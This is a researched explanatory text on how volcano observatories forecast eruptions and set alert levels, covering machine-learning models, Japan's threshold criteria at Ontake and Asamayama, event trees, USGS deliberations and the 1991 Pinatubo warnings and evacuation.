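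The Hawaiian Volcano Observatory has also sometimes chosen not to give a date. It had been using the swelling at Kīlauea between episodes of lava fountaining to forecast the next episode, but stopped before the 55th episode in October 2026 because the swelling had become irregular. Big Island Video News' *Another Eruptive Episode At Kīlauea Summit Forecast By Scientists* (2026) reports that steady swelling then returned. The observatory resumed forecasting and gave a window of October 27 to November 6 for the next episode, provided the volcano kept to its earlier pattern.

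### Forecasts by machine learning

Researchers use machine-learning models to search earthquake records for patterns that people may miss. The main difficulty is a shortage of examples, because many volcanoes have erupted only once since seismometers were installed there. One way around this is to train a model on data from many volcanoes. Ardid and colleagues (2025) did this with a total of about 73 years of recordings from 24 volcanoes, covering 41 eruptions. They tested each model only on volcanoes left out of its training.

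The models score each 48-hour stretch of data from 0 to 1. A higher score means that the data look more like the last two days before an eruption, but the score is not a probability. Given one stretch from just before an eruption and one from any other time, the models scored the pre-eruption stretch higher about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For a simple measure of how strongly the ground was shaking, the same comparison gave 74 percent for phreatic eruptions and only 50 percent for magmatic ones.

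This is real skill, but not enough to run an alert system on. The training data held about 164 stretches from just before eruptions and more than 50,000 from other times. If an alarm went off in only 5 percent of the others, it would be wrong at least 2,500 times and right at most 164 times. Neighboring stretches overlap, so the false alarms would come in clusters, but there would still be many. At Ontake, the scores stayed high through long periods without an eruption. Before the 2011 eruption of Cordón Caulle, in Chile, the models showed no response, perhaps because the recordings started only 20 days earlier.

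The test also provides limited evidence about failed eruptions. Ardid and colleagues labeled everything outside the 48 hours before an eruption as non-eruptive, including long calm periods. A model can therefore score well by telling restless days from ordinary ones, even if it cannot tell magma that will erupt from magma that will stall.

A detector without machine learning did better at a single volcano. It uses one seismometer to pick up the slight ground movement caused by magma forcing its way into rock. The German research center GFZ reports that over ten years at Piton de la Fournaise, on Réunion, it gave warning of 92 percent of 24 eruptions, from minutes to eight hours ahead. Fourteen percent of its warnings were false alarms, in which magma moved but did not erupt. Piton de la Fournaise erupts often and scientists know it unusually well, so the detector may do worse elsewhere. *Changes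 in the Long-Term Geophysical Eruptive Precursors at Piton de la Fournaise* describes how even this volcano's warning signs shifted, which led to some false and some late alerts.

Imperfect forecasts can still be useful. Ardid, Dempsey and Cronin (2026), in *Integrating Transfer Learning and Socio-Economic Value Metrics to Improve Eruption Forecasting*, estimated that machine-learning forecasts could have cut avoidable losses by 30 to 90 percent at Whakaari in 2019, at Ontake in 2014 and in some hypothetical disasters. The benefit was greatest when they set the alarm threshold to miss as few eruptions as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. These estimates were made in hindsight, using known eruptions, and they assume that people would keep responding after several false alarms.

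## How does an observatory decide which level to set?

Scientists choose a level in three main ways. They compare readings with preset thresholds, estimate the probability of an eruption, or discuss the evidence until most of them agree. The methods overlap, but Japanese officials rely mainly on thresholds and American scientists on discussion. The American team that helps other countries during volcanic crises often estimates probabilities.

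### Thresholds drawn from past eruptions

After Ontake erupted in 2014 without its alert level having been raised, the Japan Meteorological Agency re-examined its criteria for setting levels at every volcano, and it began publishing them in 2016. According to Takagi and Yamasato, the agency's monitoring officials now raise and lower levels strictly by these criteria. In many other countries, volcanologists make the decision.

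The simplest criterion is a count of earthquakes. Suppose a volcano has had three eruptions of the size that calls for Level 2, and the busiest days before them had 60, 70 and 30 earthquakes. The agency would set the threshold at 30 a day, the lowest of the three, so that a warning would have come before each eruption. It would keep that threshold even if the volcano once had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting. The agency accepts more false alarms to miss fewer eruptions. Up to March 2025, an eruption followed the warning in only 14 of 69 episodes of unrest.

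A threshold based on three eruptions is still less cautious than it looks. If the next eruption is of the same kind, it has a one in four chance of showing the weakest signs of the four, and then the count may never reach 30. Something similar happened at Ontake, where the signs were weaker in 2014 than in 2007.

At about half of the Japanese volcanoes with alert levels, nobody has observed an eruption. For some of them, the agency borrows criteria from a similar volcano. Midagahara and Nikko-Shiranesan have thresholds based on Ontake, because all three are made of andesite, a common volcanic rock. If the agency can't find a suitable match, it uses the worst unrest on record. If a volcano's busiest day had 100 earthquakes, the threshold for Level 2 would be 100 earthquakes in a day.

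The threshold of 100 earthquakes a day has a much weaker basis than the threshold of 30. The lower figure was the smallest daily peak known to have come before an eruption, while 100 is the largest known to have led to nothing. An eruption might well follow a day with 80 earthquakes, and officials using this criterion would have had no reason to raise the level. Philippine scientists are more reluctant to set numbers without a record. They have numerical criteria only for Pinatubo and Taal, where people have observed many eruptions, and use descriptions at the other four volcanoes with alert levels.

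The agency rarely relies on a daily count alone. Until May 2025, one trigger for Level 2 at Ontake was 50 earthquakes in a day. After unrest that January, the agency changed this to 50 in 24 hours or 100 in ten days, according to its notice of changes to the Ontake criteria, *御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準の主な変更点* (2025). Ten earthquakes a day for ten days are now enough, whereas 40 a day could have continued indefinitely under the old count without triggering Level 2. Officials also raise the level for strong or prolonged tremor, for a tiny ash eruption, or for a smaller rise in earthquakes if the mountain swells slightly at the same time. An increase in gas is also a trigger, but the criteria set no number for it, so officials must judge what counts as an increase.

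Several moderate signs together led the Japan Meteorological Agency (2026) to raise the alert for Tokachidake, a volcano in Hokkaido, to Level 2 on June 18, 2026. The volcano had been swelling since March, and from April it gave off more gas and had slightly more earthquakes. The agency's July report (2026) records an eruption after the alert was raised.

Fixed criteria also let officials act before they understand what is happening. At Mount Aso in August 2026, stronger tremor and rapidly increasing gas emissions were enough for Level 3, Jiji Press reported, even though any link to the July earthquake was still unclear.

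### Two eruptions without the usual signs

Asamayama has one of the longest monitoring records in Japan, going back to 1911. Between 2000 and 2018, it went through its usual sequence of swelling, earthquakes and gas five times, and each time it erupted. The agency built its criteria for Level 2 around that sequence. On August 7 and 25, 2019, the volcano had small eruptions without that sequence, so officials had no grounds under the criteria to raise the level in advance.

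In hindsight, there were signs at Asamayama before the first eruption. The volcano has two kinds of shallow earthquake, one with slower shaking and one with faster shaking. In July 2019, instruments recorded about 30 of the slower kind and about 6 of the faster kind a day. In the week before the eruption, the slower ones fell to between 0 and 6 a day, while the faster ones rose to more than 10. Anyone watching only for a rise in the total number of earthquakes would have seen little to worry about. The crater floor had also cooled suddenly 11 days before the eruption.

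Takagi and Yamasato think something had partly blocked the conduit. Gas moving freely up to the crater probably causes the slower earthquakes. A blockage would stop the gas, so these earthquakes would die down and the crater floor would cool. Pressure would build underneath and cause more of the faster earthquakes. The explanation rests partly on research at Sakurajima, a similar volcano in southern Japan. It fits the 2019 readings, but nobody has confirmed it directly at Asamayama.

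In March 2024, the agency added a rule for this situation. Officials compare the average daily number of earthquakes over the past three days with the average over the past 30 days. In Takagi and Yamasato's version, they raise the level to 2 when three conditions hold at once:

- The slower earthquakes have averaged at least 25 a day over the past 30 days.
- Their three-day average is at most a tenth of their 30-day average.
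- The three-day average of the faster earthquakes is at least 1.7 times their 30-day average.

With the July 2019 counts, the slower earthquakes would have to fall from 30 a day to 3 or fewer, and the faster ones rise from 6 to just over 10. A minimum of 25 is required because a blockage can build up pressure only if enough gas was flowing beforehand. The agency's own notice, *浅間山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準の主な変更点* (2024), gives this figure as "roughly" 25. The notice also made a Level 3 criterion more exact, changing it from recurring very small eruptions to roughly 20 in 24 hours or 30 in 30 days.

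Takagi and Yamasato applied the new rule to the events of 2019. Officials would have raised the level at 7 p.m. on August 4, 75 hours before the first eruption. By 5 a.m. on August 8, the readings would no longer have met the conditions. But the agency requires officials to wait for a fixed stand-down period after activity falls before they lower the level. At Asamayama this period is about 30 days, so the volcano would still have been at Level 2 on August 25.

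Without that wait, officials would have missed the second eruption. Eighteen hours before it, both kinds of earthquake had changed sharply enough, but the slower ones had averaged fewer than 25 a day over the previous month. The same sudden change occurred in September without an eruption, and the monthly average was again too low. The minimum of 25 a day would therefore have prevented a false alarm in September, but it would also have kept officials from recognizing the danger on August 25.

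All this is weak evidence that the rule will work next time, because Takagi and Yamasato found the limits of 0.1 and 1.7 by trial and error, using the same two eruptions. The 75 hours show that the rule can fit what happened in 2019, but only later unrest of this kind can test it.

The 30-day wait has a somewhat better basis. The agency chose it to avoid changing the level too often and to ensure that no eruption since the 1960s would have begun at Level 1. If officials raise the level for a suspected blockage and no eruption follows, they can lower it about two weeks after the faster earthquakes return to their average.

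After an ordinary alert, the month begins only when all the signs have gone, which can take a long time. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2026) still had Asamayama at Level 2 in March 2026, although its gas emissions had fallen back to an earlier, lower amount by December. Shallow earthquakes took until late March to drop below a monthly average of about 30 a day. By June the volcano was no longer at a raised alert level.

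The agency has numerical thresholds for only some decisions. Its full criteria for Asamayama, *浅間山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準* (2024), call for Level 3 at about 50 of the faster earthquakes in 12 hours if ground tilt measurements are unavailable. Officials make an overall judgment when deciding whether to lower the level from 5, where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Multiplying along an event tree

Most thresholds cover one kind of sign at a time. Scientists use the Volcanic Unrest Index, a worksheet that Potter and colleagues introduced in 2015, to combine several kinds of sign into one rough rating of how intense the unrest is. The rating is not a probability. Takagi and Yamasato point out that scientists still make it by comparing the volcano with its own past or with similar volcanoes, so a short record is as much of a problem as it is for Japan's thresholds.

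Scientists can use an event tree to estimate the probability of a particular outcome. The tree in Newhall and Hoblitt's *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises* (2002) begins with a broad question, such as whether rising magma is causing the unrest, and branches into narrower ones. At each step, scientists estimate how likely an event is if everything before it on the branch has happened. They multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the outcome at the end of the branch.

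Newhall and Hoblitt work through an invented volcano, Montaña, which has just become restless, and a town 10 kilometers to the north. The earthquakes so far are consistent with rising magma but don't prove it, so they guess a probability of 0.5. To estimate whether the magma will erupt, they use the volcano's history. In 400 years it has had eight magmatic eruptions, and eight other episodes in which magma caused unrest but did not erupt. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence, then gives:

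P(eruption, given unrest) = (1 × 0.02) / (1 × 0.02 + 0.0204 × 0.98) = 0.5

Here 0.02 is the chance of an eruption in any one year, and 0.98 is the chance of none. The 1 means that unrest always comes before a magmatic eruption, and 0.0204 is the share of years without an eruption that had unrest (8 out of 392). The unrest raises the probability of an eruption from 2 percent to 50 percent, provided magma is causing the unrest. If 32 of those 392 years had had unrest instead of eight, the probability would be only 20 percent.

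The rest of the branch follows one resident of the town through a moderately explosive eruption:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Magma is causing the unrest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The magma erupts | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The eruption is moderately explosive | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| It produces a pyroclastic flow | 0.9 | 0.034 |
| The flow heads north | 0.3 | 0.010 |
| It travels at least 10 kilometers | 0.2 | 0.0020 |
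| The resident has not left | 0.5 | 0.0010 |
| The flow kills the resident | 0.95 | 0.00096 |

The resident's chance of dying in this way is about 1 in 1,000, roughly the yearly risk of a dangerous job such as logging. To get the total risk, scientists have to add the other branches of the tree, including unlikely ones, which can add more risk than this one. Newhall and Hoblitt give a strongly explosive eruption, the least likely size, a probability of only 0.05, but its pyroclastic flows would be much more likely to cross the crater's northern rim and reach the town. Using the lower of their figures for that branch, the chance that a flow reaches the town is about 0.005, compared with 0.002 for the moderate eruption.

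The numbers are rough. When Newhall and Hoblitt deliberately raised or lowered their estimates, the final result could change by more than a factor of ten, though it usually stayed within a factor of ten when they used only assumptions they thought really likely. They had been reluctant to give such uncertain figures at Mount St. Helens, but officials and loggers told them that any number from a geologist was better than one that non-geologists would have to guess.

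The Volcano Disaster Assistance Program, the American team that helps other countries, increasingly uses event trees. *Use of Bayesian event trees in semi-quantitative volcano eruption forecasting* describes how the program's scientists combine worldwide data, local measurements and expert judgment until they agree on the probabilities. They rely more on judgment where the volcano's history is poorly known. *Guidelines for volcano-observatory operations during crises* mentions event trees for the Indonesian volcanoes Agung and Sinabung, and recommends the method partly because it helps an observatory keep track of what it doesn't know. Researchers later applied a related method, the Bayesian network, to the 1976 crisis on Guadeloupe.

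Even with an event tree, someone must decide how probable an eruption has to be before the alert level rises from Advisory to Watch. The American definitions of these levels don't include a probability threshold.

### How American scientists reach a decision

Fearnley (2011), in *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system*, describes a 2008 meeting at the Cascades Volcano Observatory. Mount St. Helens had been quiet for some time, and the scientists had to decide whether to lower its alert level from Advisory to Normal. Nearly all the staff attended, and colleagues from the University of Washington and other agencies joined by phone. Each group, including the seismologists and gas specialists, presented and interpreted its data before a group discussion. Many thought the volcano was no longer active, but some of the data suggested otherwise. The scientist in charge, a senior colleague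 who holds the post for three to five years, kept the level at Advisory and planned to review it a month later.

Nobody at the meeting used an event tree. Many of the scientists Fearnley interviewed liked trees, but mainly for crises. Some objected that the probabilities were subjective anyway and that they could learn little about their own volcano from data on others. Others valued trees because they leave a written record of how a team reached its decision.

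American observatories used numerical thresholds only to alert a scientist. A magnitude 3 earthquake, for example, could automatically page the scientist on duty, who then checked whether bad weather or a passing helicopter had disturbed the instruments. A manager told Fearnley that no reading marked the point where a volcano erupts, so changing the level had to be a conscious scientific decision.

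The scientists disagreed about how much evidence they needed to raise the level. Some would raise it for any clear anomaly, even if nothing came of it. Others would wait until they were nearly certain, to avoid being wrong. A senior scientist in Alaska said the observatory tended to raise levels fairly quickly and keep them up too long, but in hindsight should probably have raised them even sooner.

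Officially, the level depends only on the volcano, but the scientists also considered the consequences of changing it. At most of the observatories, going to Watch meant staffing the office around the clock and putting other work aside. Airlines spend more on fuel when they route flights around a volcano at orange or red. One scientist said that some erupting volcanoes stayed below orange because they posed no significant risk to aircraft. Another said that minor activity might lead to a color change only if a pilot happened to see and report it.

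In 1997, the scientist in charge at Long Valley, in California, was close to raising the level a few days before a women's World Cup ski race at Mammoth Mountain. Cancelling the race could have badly hurt the town if nothing happened, but people would have blamed the observatory if the unrest had grown worse without a warning. The scientist waited a few hours, and the activity subsided. The scientist said the race was on their mind but did not determine the decision.

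That example also shows that such influences are hard to measure. The interviews show that scientists consider costs and consequences, but not how often this changes the level they choose. One senior scientist in Alaska insisted that the observatory would go to orange whenever the volcano's activity warranted it, regardless of the economic effects. Fearnley gave more weight to the other accounts and concluded in *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level* (2013) that a change of level depends on a "complex negotiation of perceived social and environmental risks".

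### Should scientists think about the consequences?

In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, Paolo Papale, a volcanologist in Italy, argues that alert levels imply scientists can predict eruptions better than their knowledge of a volcano justifies. He would instead have scientists give probabilities based only on science and leave officials to decide what to do.

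Fearnley and Beaven reply that scientists can't confine themselves to science when they have to explain it to people who must act on it. They suggest Papale's view may reflect his work at an institute devoted mainly to research, whereas the USGS has to serve the public directly. Some of the American scientists also feared officials would not know what to do with a probability.

Papale is right that a probability would make it easier to see where the science ends and the decision begins. The experience of loggers and officials at Mount St. Helens also suggests that people cope with rough numbers better than some scientists expect. But a probability can hide judgment too. Half the steps in the Montaña example could change with a different expert's guess, and an expert who is worried about a town may guess high. Separating the roles would also leave officials with a hard question they may never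 have faced. Scientists told Fearnley that emergency managers often asked them privately what they, the scientists, would do if they lived there.

Settling more of the decision before a crisis may help. Japan's local councils, for example, agree in advance on what each level requires. In Alaska, Hawaii and parts of the western United States, scientists and officials write coordination plans that list the hazards, the landowners and each agency's role. They also meet regularly, so officials learn how worried a particular scientist is likely to be at a given level, and scientists learn what an evacuation would involve.

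Phone calls also let scientists alert agencies sooner. Users told Fearnley and Beaven that a change of level counts as a formal warning under American law, which encourages observatories to wait until they are more certain. A phone call isn't a formal warning, so a scientist can call early to share a concern and explain the doubts. A Forest Service official complained that after Mount St. Helens became active in 2004, people sat debating the wording of a statement when those near the volcano needed a call. "We just need to know that something has changed," the official said. But these calls go only to agencies on the observatory's list, so hikers or residents may hear nothing until the scientists have agreed on a level.

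## How did staged warnings work before Pinatubo erupted in 1991?

Mount Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, produced one of the largest eruptions of the twentieth century on June 15, 1991. More than 60,000 people had heeded warnings and left before the worst of it. Until that spring, few people nearby thought of the mountain as a volcano, because it had not erupted for about 500 years. More than 30,000 people lived on its slopes, many of them Aetas, the area's indigenous people, and about half a million lived on the plains below. Clark, a large American air base, lay within 25 kilometers of the summit.

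The fullest account is *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* (1996), by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, the scientists who issued the warnings. They worked for the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS), the country's volcano observatory, and for USGS, and they are frank about their mistakes.

### From a reassuring memo to the first evacuation

On July 16, 1990, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck about 100 kilometers northeast of Pinatubo. In early August, Aeta villagers and a Catholic missionary, Sister Emma Fondevilla, reported rumbling, cracks in the ground and a landslide high on the mountain. PHIVOLCS sent a team, which found steam and hot ground in a place where both were normal. The team blamed the landslide on aftershocks and heavy rain. In a memo to the provincial governor on August 6, it described the events as "not related with any volcanic activity".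 Residents kept feeling earthquakes for weeks. Wolfe and Hoblitt, in *Overview of the Eruptions*, suggest with hindsight that the volcano may have been reawakening. PHIVOLCS had no instruments on the mountain that could have shown whether it was.

Villagers began feeling earthquakes again in mid-March 1991. On April 2, steam explosions opened a line of vents 1.5 kilometers long on the upper north slope and dropped ash on villages 10 kilometers away. Sister Emma went back to PHIVOLCS, and on April 5 its scientists set up a portable seismograph. It recorded more than 200 small earthquakes in the first 24 hours. The scientists could not tell whether hot groundwater or magma was responsible, but they recommended that everyone within 10 kilometers of the summit leave. About 5,000 Aetas moved into camps, and some later went home.

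This first evacuation came five weeks before Pinatubo had any alert levels. In their early bulletins, the scientists simply called the volcano "unstable".

### What 500 tonnes of gas ruled out

PHIVOLCS had few instruments to spare because Taal, a volcano close to Manila, was also restless. The agency asked for American help, and three USGS scientists arrived on April 23. The two agencies set up a joint observatory at Clark and placed seven seismometers around the mountain. By May 7 they could locate the earthquakes.

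The team was weighing three explanations for the unrest, each of which should have produced different readings:

- If hot groundwater was the cause, all the earthquakes would be shallow and little sulfur dioxide would escape, because most of the sulfur would come out as a different gas, hydrogen sulfide.
- If ordinary faults were slipping, the earthquakes might all lie away from the volcano, again with little or no sulfur dioxide.
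- If magma was the cause, there could be small earthquakes at various depths beneath the volcano, perhaps with sulfur dioxide.

The earthquakes alone did not show whether magma was causing the unrest. Most occurred about 5 kilometers northwest of the summit and several kilometers down, which was too deep for hot groundwater to be the cause, but they lay under a zone of young faults that could have caused them. The team also needed to measure the sulfur dioxide in the plume by flying under it with an instrument that detects how much ultraviolet light the gas absorbs. For weeks nobody would lend them a suitable plane, so on May 13 they tried it from an Air Force helicopter, although the rotor blades interfered with the readings.

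The result was about 500 tonnes of sulfur dioxide a day. Slipping faults could not explain that much gas, and hot groundwater probably could not either, so magma was almost certainly involved. Daag, Tubianosa and colleagues, in *Monitoring Sulfur Dioxide Emission at Mount Pinatubo*, put the error from wind speed alone at up to 30 percent in a good breeze and as much as 100 percent in light winds. But the conclusion depended only on there being a lot of gas.

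By May 28 the emissions had grown tenfold, to about 5,000 tonnes a day, and the team took this to mean that the magma was rising. They later saw that emissions might also have increased because the groundwater that had been absorbing the gas was boiling away. The amount of gas also did not show how large an eruption would be. Daag and colleagues point out that Etna and several other volcanoes had given off as much gas without then having a large explosive eruption.

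On May 19, an overseas expert who had analyzed only the early earthquake recordings advised by fax that the swarm was "not very dangerous" in itself, though it needed watching. The gas data helped the team decide to set this advice aside. Punongbayan and colleagues believe the advice could have been disastrous without the other data, because people in the Philippines often deferred to foreign experts.

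Harlow, Power and colleagues recall in *Precursory Seismicity and Forecasting of the June 15, 1991, Eruption* that through the end of May they put the chance that Pinatubo would erupt at very roughly 50 percent. Similar earthquakes had continued for months or years at Rabaul, Long Valley and Campi Flegrei in Italy without leading directly to an eruption.

### Five levels and no promised prediction

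The team introduced its alert scale on May 13, the day of the first gas measurement, and put Pinatubo at Level 2.

| Level | Signs | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | Quiet, at background | No eruption in the foreseeable future |
| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | Magma, faults or hot groundwater may be the cause; no eruption imminent |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with positive evidence of magma | Magma has probably intruded and could eventually erupt |
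| 3 | Fairly strong, increasing unrest, with many shallow earthquakes, faster ground movement and more gas | Eruption possible within 2 weeks if the trend continues |
| 4 | Intense unrest, with steady tremor or many low-frequency earthquakes | Eruption possible within 24 hours |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

The scientists based the alert scale on the scales for Rabaul, Redoubt and Long Valley. They meant it to describe unrest because they did not think they could promise a prediction. They had no readings from Pinatubo in a quiet period and did not know what signs had come before its earlier eruptions. Nobody had monitored an eruption that large at any volcano.

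The time windows at Levels 3 and 4 were meant to show a shrinking margin of safety. At Level 2, the scientists thought an eruption within two weeks was unlikely. At Level 3, they could no longer say that, but they still thought an eruption within 24 hours was unlikely. At Level 4, they could no longer say that an eruption within 24 hours was unlikely.

Journalists and the public at first misread "eruption possible within 2 weeks" as meaning that the volcano would erupt exactly two weeks after the announcement. When the scientists corrected them, they took it to mean that an eruption was certain within those two weeks. Punongbayan and colleagues think the Pilipino for "might occur" would have been clearer than the English "possible". It probably would have helped, but people are likely to read any deadline printed beside an alert level as a forecast. Most of the officials the scientists met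 also wanted a best guess, because they had no easy way to use uncertainty in a decision.

The order of the levels caused much less trouble. Officials understood that Level 3 called for urgent preparations and that Level 4 meant people near the volcano had to leave. Civil defense offices and the military bases began writing plans loosely tied to the levels.

The scale also had stand-down periods. After activity fell, the team had to wait a week before going from Level 4 to Level 3, and 72 hours before going from Level 3 to Level 2, so that they wouldn't lower the alert during a lull just before an eruption. Only the director of PHIVOLCS, Raymundo Punongbayan, could change the level. Scientists were working on both sides of the volcano and in the capital region, and without this rule they might have announced different levels.

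The team also drew a hazard map, because the alert levels did not show which places were in danger. Its members had only an hour or two a day for geology, but they found that pyroclastic flows had repeatedly reached about 20 kilometers from the summit. Charcoal in the deposits suggested a large eruption every 500 to 1,000 years. They told officials that they did not know whether Pinatubo would erupt, but that an eruption would almost certainly be a big one. The map they released on May 23 showed Clark at the edge of the area that pyroclastic flows could reach.

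On May 17 the team showed the head of civil defense and the commanders at Clark a probability tree for the next year. Its branches went from the cause of the unrest to the size of an eruption, then to the direction and reach of the flows. The scientists put the chance of a pyroclastic flow reaching the base at about 3 percent, with an error of at least a factor of ten either way. Air Force officers considered that risk unacceptably high. Punongbayan and colleagues worried that such numbers made their knowledge look better than it was, and they never learned whether anyone used the tree in later decisions.

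A videotape by the French volcanologist Maurice Krafft persuaded more people. It showed what pyroclastic flows, ash and mudflows do to houses and people, and the team played it for everyone from village residents to President Corazon Aquino. Viewers usually reacted with shock or disbelief at first, but some skeptics began to plan.

### Ten days in June

The level and the recommended evacuation zone each went up three times in June.

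| Date | Level | Recommended zone, from the summit | People who had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 | 3 | 10 km | About 10,000 Aetas moved to camps, some for the second time |
| June 7 | 4 | 20 km on the west side, by order of the province | Not recorded |
| June 9 | 5 | 20 km on all sides | About 25,000 |
| June 14 | 5 | 30 km | 45,000 to 50,000 in camps, plus 14,500 from Clark |
| June 15 | 5 | 40 km | Not recorded |

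In the first days of June, earthquakes began to cluster beneath the steam vents near the summit, and more ash came out with the steam. On the evening of June 3, the scientists discussed going to Level 3. But Pinatubo had been "teasing" them for weeks, as they put it, and they decided to wait and see whether the ash continued and the earthquakes became shallower. The wait took two of the nine days left before the first large explosion.

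The scientists raised the alert to Level 3 on June 5. Earthquakes and ash had increased further, while sulfur dioxide emissions had dropped to 260 tonnes a day, about a twentieth of what they had been a week earlier. The scientists suspected that a hardened crust on the rising magma was holding the gas in. They were also reacting to a report of a new lava spine, which turned out to be false. The announcement allowed for a return to Level 2. It led to more Aetas being moved into camps and forced the provincial authorities and both American bases to speed up their plans.

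The team could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion from the drop in gas, because it might also have meant that the magma had stalled. Chris Newhall, one of the USGS scientists, recalls a precedent in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't* (2021). In April 1980, the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff concluded from very low sulfur dioxide at Mount St. Helens that the volcano would not erupt seriously, but it did six weeks later.

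On June 7 an intense swarm of earthquakes struck beneath the vents, and a tiltmeter showed the mountain swelling. The scientists raised the alert to Level 4 during the swarm, before anyone had seen fresh magma. The next morning, observers in the air saw a small lava dome. Strictly speaking, this was already an eruption, so it met the table's definition of Level 5. The team had meant that level for large explosive eruptions but had left the words "large explosive" out of the definition.

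Then the volcano went quiet for about 30 hours. After a full day at Level 4 without an explosion, reporters complained that the prediction had been wrong. One military commander had understood the level to mean that 24 hours remained to evacuate Clark. Harlow and colleagues recall that some of the scientists felt they had overreacted, while others were sure the earthquakes would return. Because activity had dropped late on June 7, the stand-down period would have kept Pinatubo at Level 4 until at least June 14, even if the doubters had wanted to lower the level after one calm day.

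The earthquakes returned on June 9. That afternoon PHIVOLCS observers 22 kilometers northwest of the summit saw billowing ash clouds run 4 to 5 kilometers down the valleys. Sabit, Pigtain and de la Cruz explain in *The West-Side Story* that the clouds looked like pyroclastic flows from the observers' position. PHIVOLCS declared Level 5. A later flight showed that the clouds had moved slowly and left only a thin layer of ash. Newhall writes that some of the team thought Level 5 was premature, and in his slides, *The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo and its muddy aftermath*, he calls it "premature, but helpful".

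Two of the three increases were therefore based partly on false reports. The report of a lava spine probably mattered little, since the gas and earthquakes already pointed to Level 3. The report of a pyroclastic flow was the immediate reason for Level 5, and without it the team might have stayed at Level 4 for a few more days. Level 5 got more people out. It also came with advice that pyroclastic flows could reach an evacuation camp at Ugik, 12 kilometers from the summit, and officials moved the camp. Three days later, a surge of hot ash almost caught some news reporters there.

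On June 10, 14,500 American personnel and family members left Clark for the naval station at Subic Bay. About 1,500 Americans and a similar number of Filipino troops stayed behind to guard the base. The decision was politically awkward because the two governments were negotiating over the future of the bases. The mayor of neighboring Angeles City accused the Americans of "overreacting". The scientists moved 5 kilometers to the far edge of the base for their own safety, which did more to convince some Air Force officials than the briefings had. The volcano emitted more than 13,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide that day, more than the instrument could measure.

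On the afternoon of June 11, only weak steam rose from the vents. At 8:51 the next morning, Pinatubo exploded and sent up a column of ash about 20 kilometers high. Three more large explosions followed by early afternoon on June 14. After that, the explosions came closer together and the surges became more dangerous. The climax began at 1:42 p.m. on June 15, lasted about nine hours and left a crater 2.5 kilometers wide where the summit had been. PHIVOLCS recommended the 40-kilometer zone that evening. By then the scientists had fled Clark, a typhoon hid the volcano and the monitoring network no longer worked.

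The evacuation zones were circles, even though the team had mapped which valleys were most dangerous. Civil defense officials wanted something they could draw with a pencil and string, and a circle was easy to enlarge. As a result, some people left homes that were safe from the flows while others in danger waited for transport.

### Who died and who had heard the warnings

Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that the eruption killed 200 to 300 people. About 180 of them died under collapsed roofs, several tens in pyroclastic flows and several tens more in mudflows. Newhall's later figure is about 400, again mostly from collapsed roofs. Moving people also has dangers, and the slides list about 500 further deaths from measles in the evacuation camps.

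The biggest failure of the warnings was that few of them mentioned the danger of roofs collapsing under ash. The team had treated ash as a nuisance, and one version of its map showed ash falling only where the usual winds would carry it. Typhoon Yunya arrived on the day the eruption peaked, blew ash in other directions and soaked it with rain, which made it far heavier. Earthquakes then shook the overloaded roofs. Scientists had warned on June 14 that the typhoon would spread the ash, but Pinatubo had been at the highest alert level since June 9, so they could not signal the new danger by raising the level again. The 40-kilometer evacuation, which they recommended mainly out of fear of pyroclastic flows, saved some lives by getting people out of their houses.

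Warnings to aviation also fell short. Notices had gone out for Philippine airspace, but airlines farther downwind were unprepared, and ash over Indochina damaged more than a dozen aircraft.

Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 of the people who left escaped certain death, which is about the number who lived in the area the eruption devastated. The estimate is right only if they would all have stayed without the warnings, and many would surely have fled when they saw the explosions of June 12. Some, particularly those without transport, might not have got far enough in three days, so the warnings probably still saved thousands.

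*People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, reports interviews with 234 people from inside the 40-kilometer zone, held within a month of the eruption. It found that 71 percent had known of the danger before June 9. This includes 9 percent who had only noticed the signs for themselves, so the warnings had reached about 62 percent. Roughly a quarter had still had no warning from anyone when the large explosions began on June 12. The survey covered only survivors, but that matters little here because so few of the people at risk died.

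Of the people interviewed, 86 percent received evacuation orders, but almost a third of those who received one got it two or more days late. That was a long delay, because the first large explosion came only five days after the order for the 20-kilometer zone. Nearly everyone who never received an order lived more than 20 kilometers from the volcano, in a zone that was in force for just a few days.

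In all, 58 percent left when and how they were told to, and 11 percent left early or without an order. Another 23 percent delayed, and 6 percent sent away only part of the household or let members go back. Some did not expect the eruption to reach them. Others had crops to harvest or animals to feed, could not walk far, or trusted that their god, Apo Namalyari, would protect them. One group of Aetas boarded the wrong buses because they could not read the destination signs. After others corrected them twice, they were so embarrassed that they went back up the mountain. In another village, a pastor persuaded reluctant residents to leave, but they put it off until morning and spent the night in caves, where pyroclastic flows killed them.

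Villages where LAKAS, an Aeta organization, was active responded best. Everyone there received the warnings, and all but one old man left promptly. The villagers had seen the Krafft video and heard the danger explained in person. They may also have been more willing to believe the warnings because LAKAS members had reported the first explosions to PHIVOLCS themselves.

### Level 5 for a harmless dome

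PHIVOLCS lowered Pinatubo's alert from Level 5 to Level 3 on September 4, 1991, and to Level 2 in December. Earthquakes returned in July 1992, and the scientists raised the alert to Level 3 again. On July 14, magma reached the surface and began to build a new dome inside the crater. The scientists didn't expect a repeat of 1991, but the alert table still defined Level 5 as any eruption in progress, so they raised the alert straight from Level 3 to Level 5 and kept it there until December.

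Residents could see no eruption, but they did see explosions on the lower slopes, where rain and mudflows hit deposits still hot from the year before. When they asked whether Level 5 referred to these explosions, PHIVOLCS had to tell them it did not.

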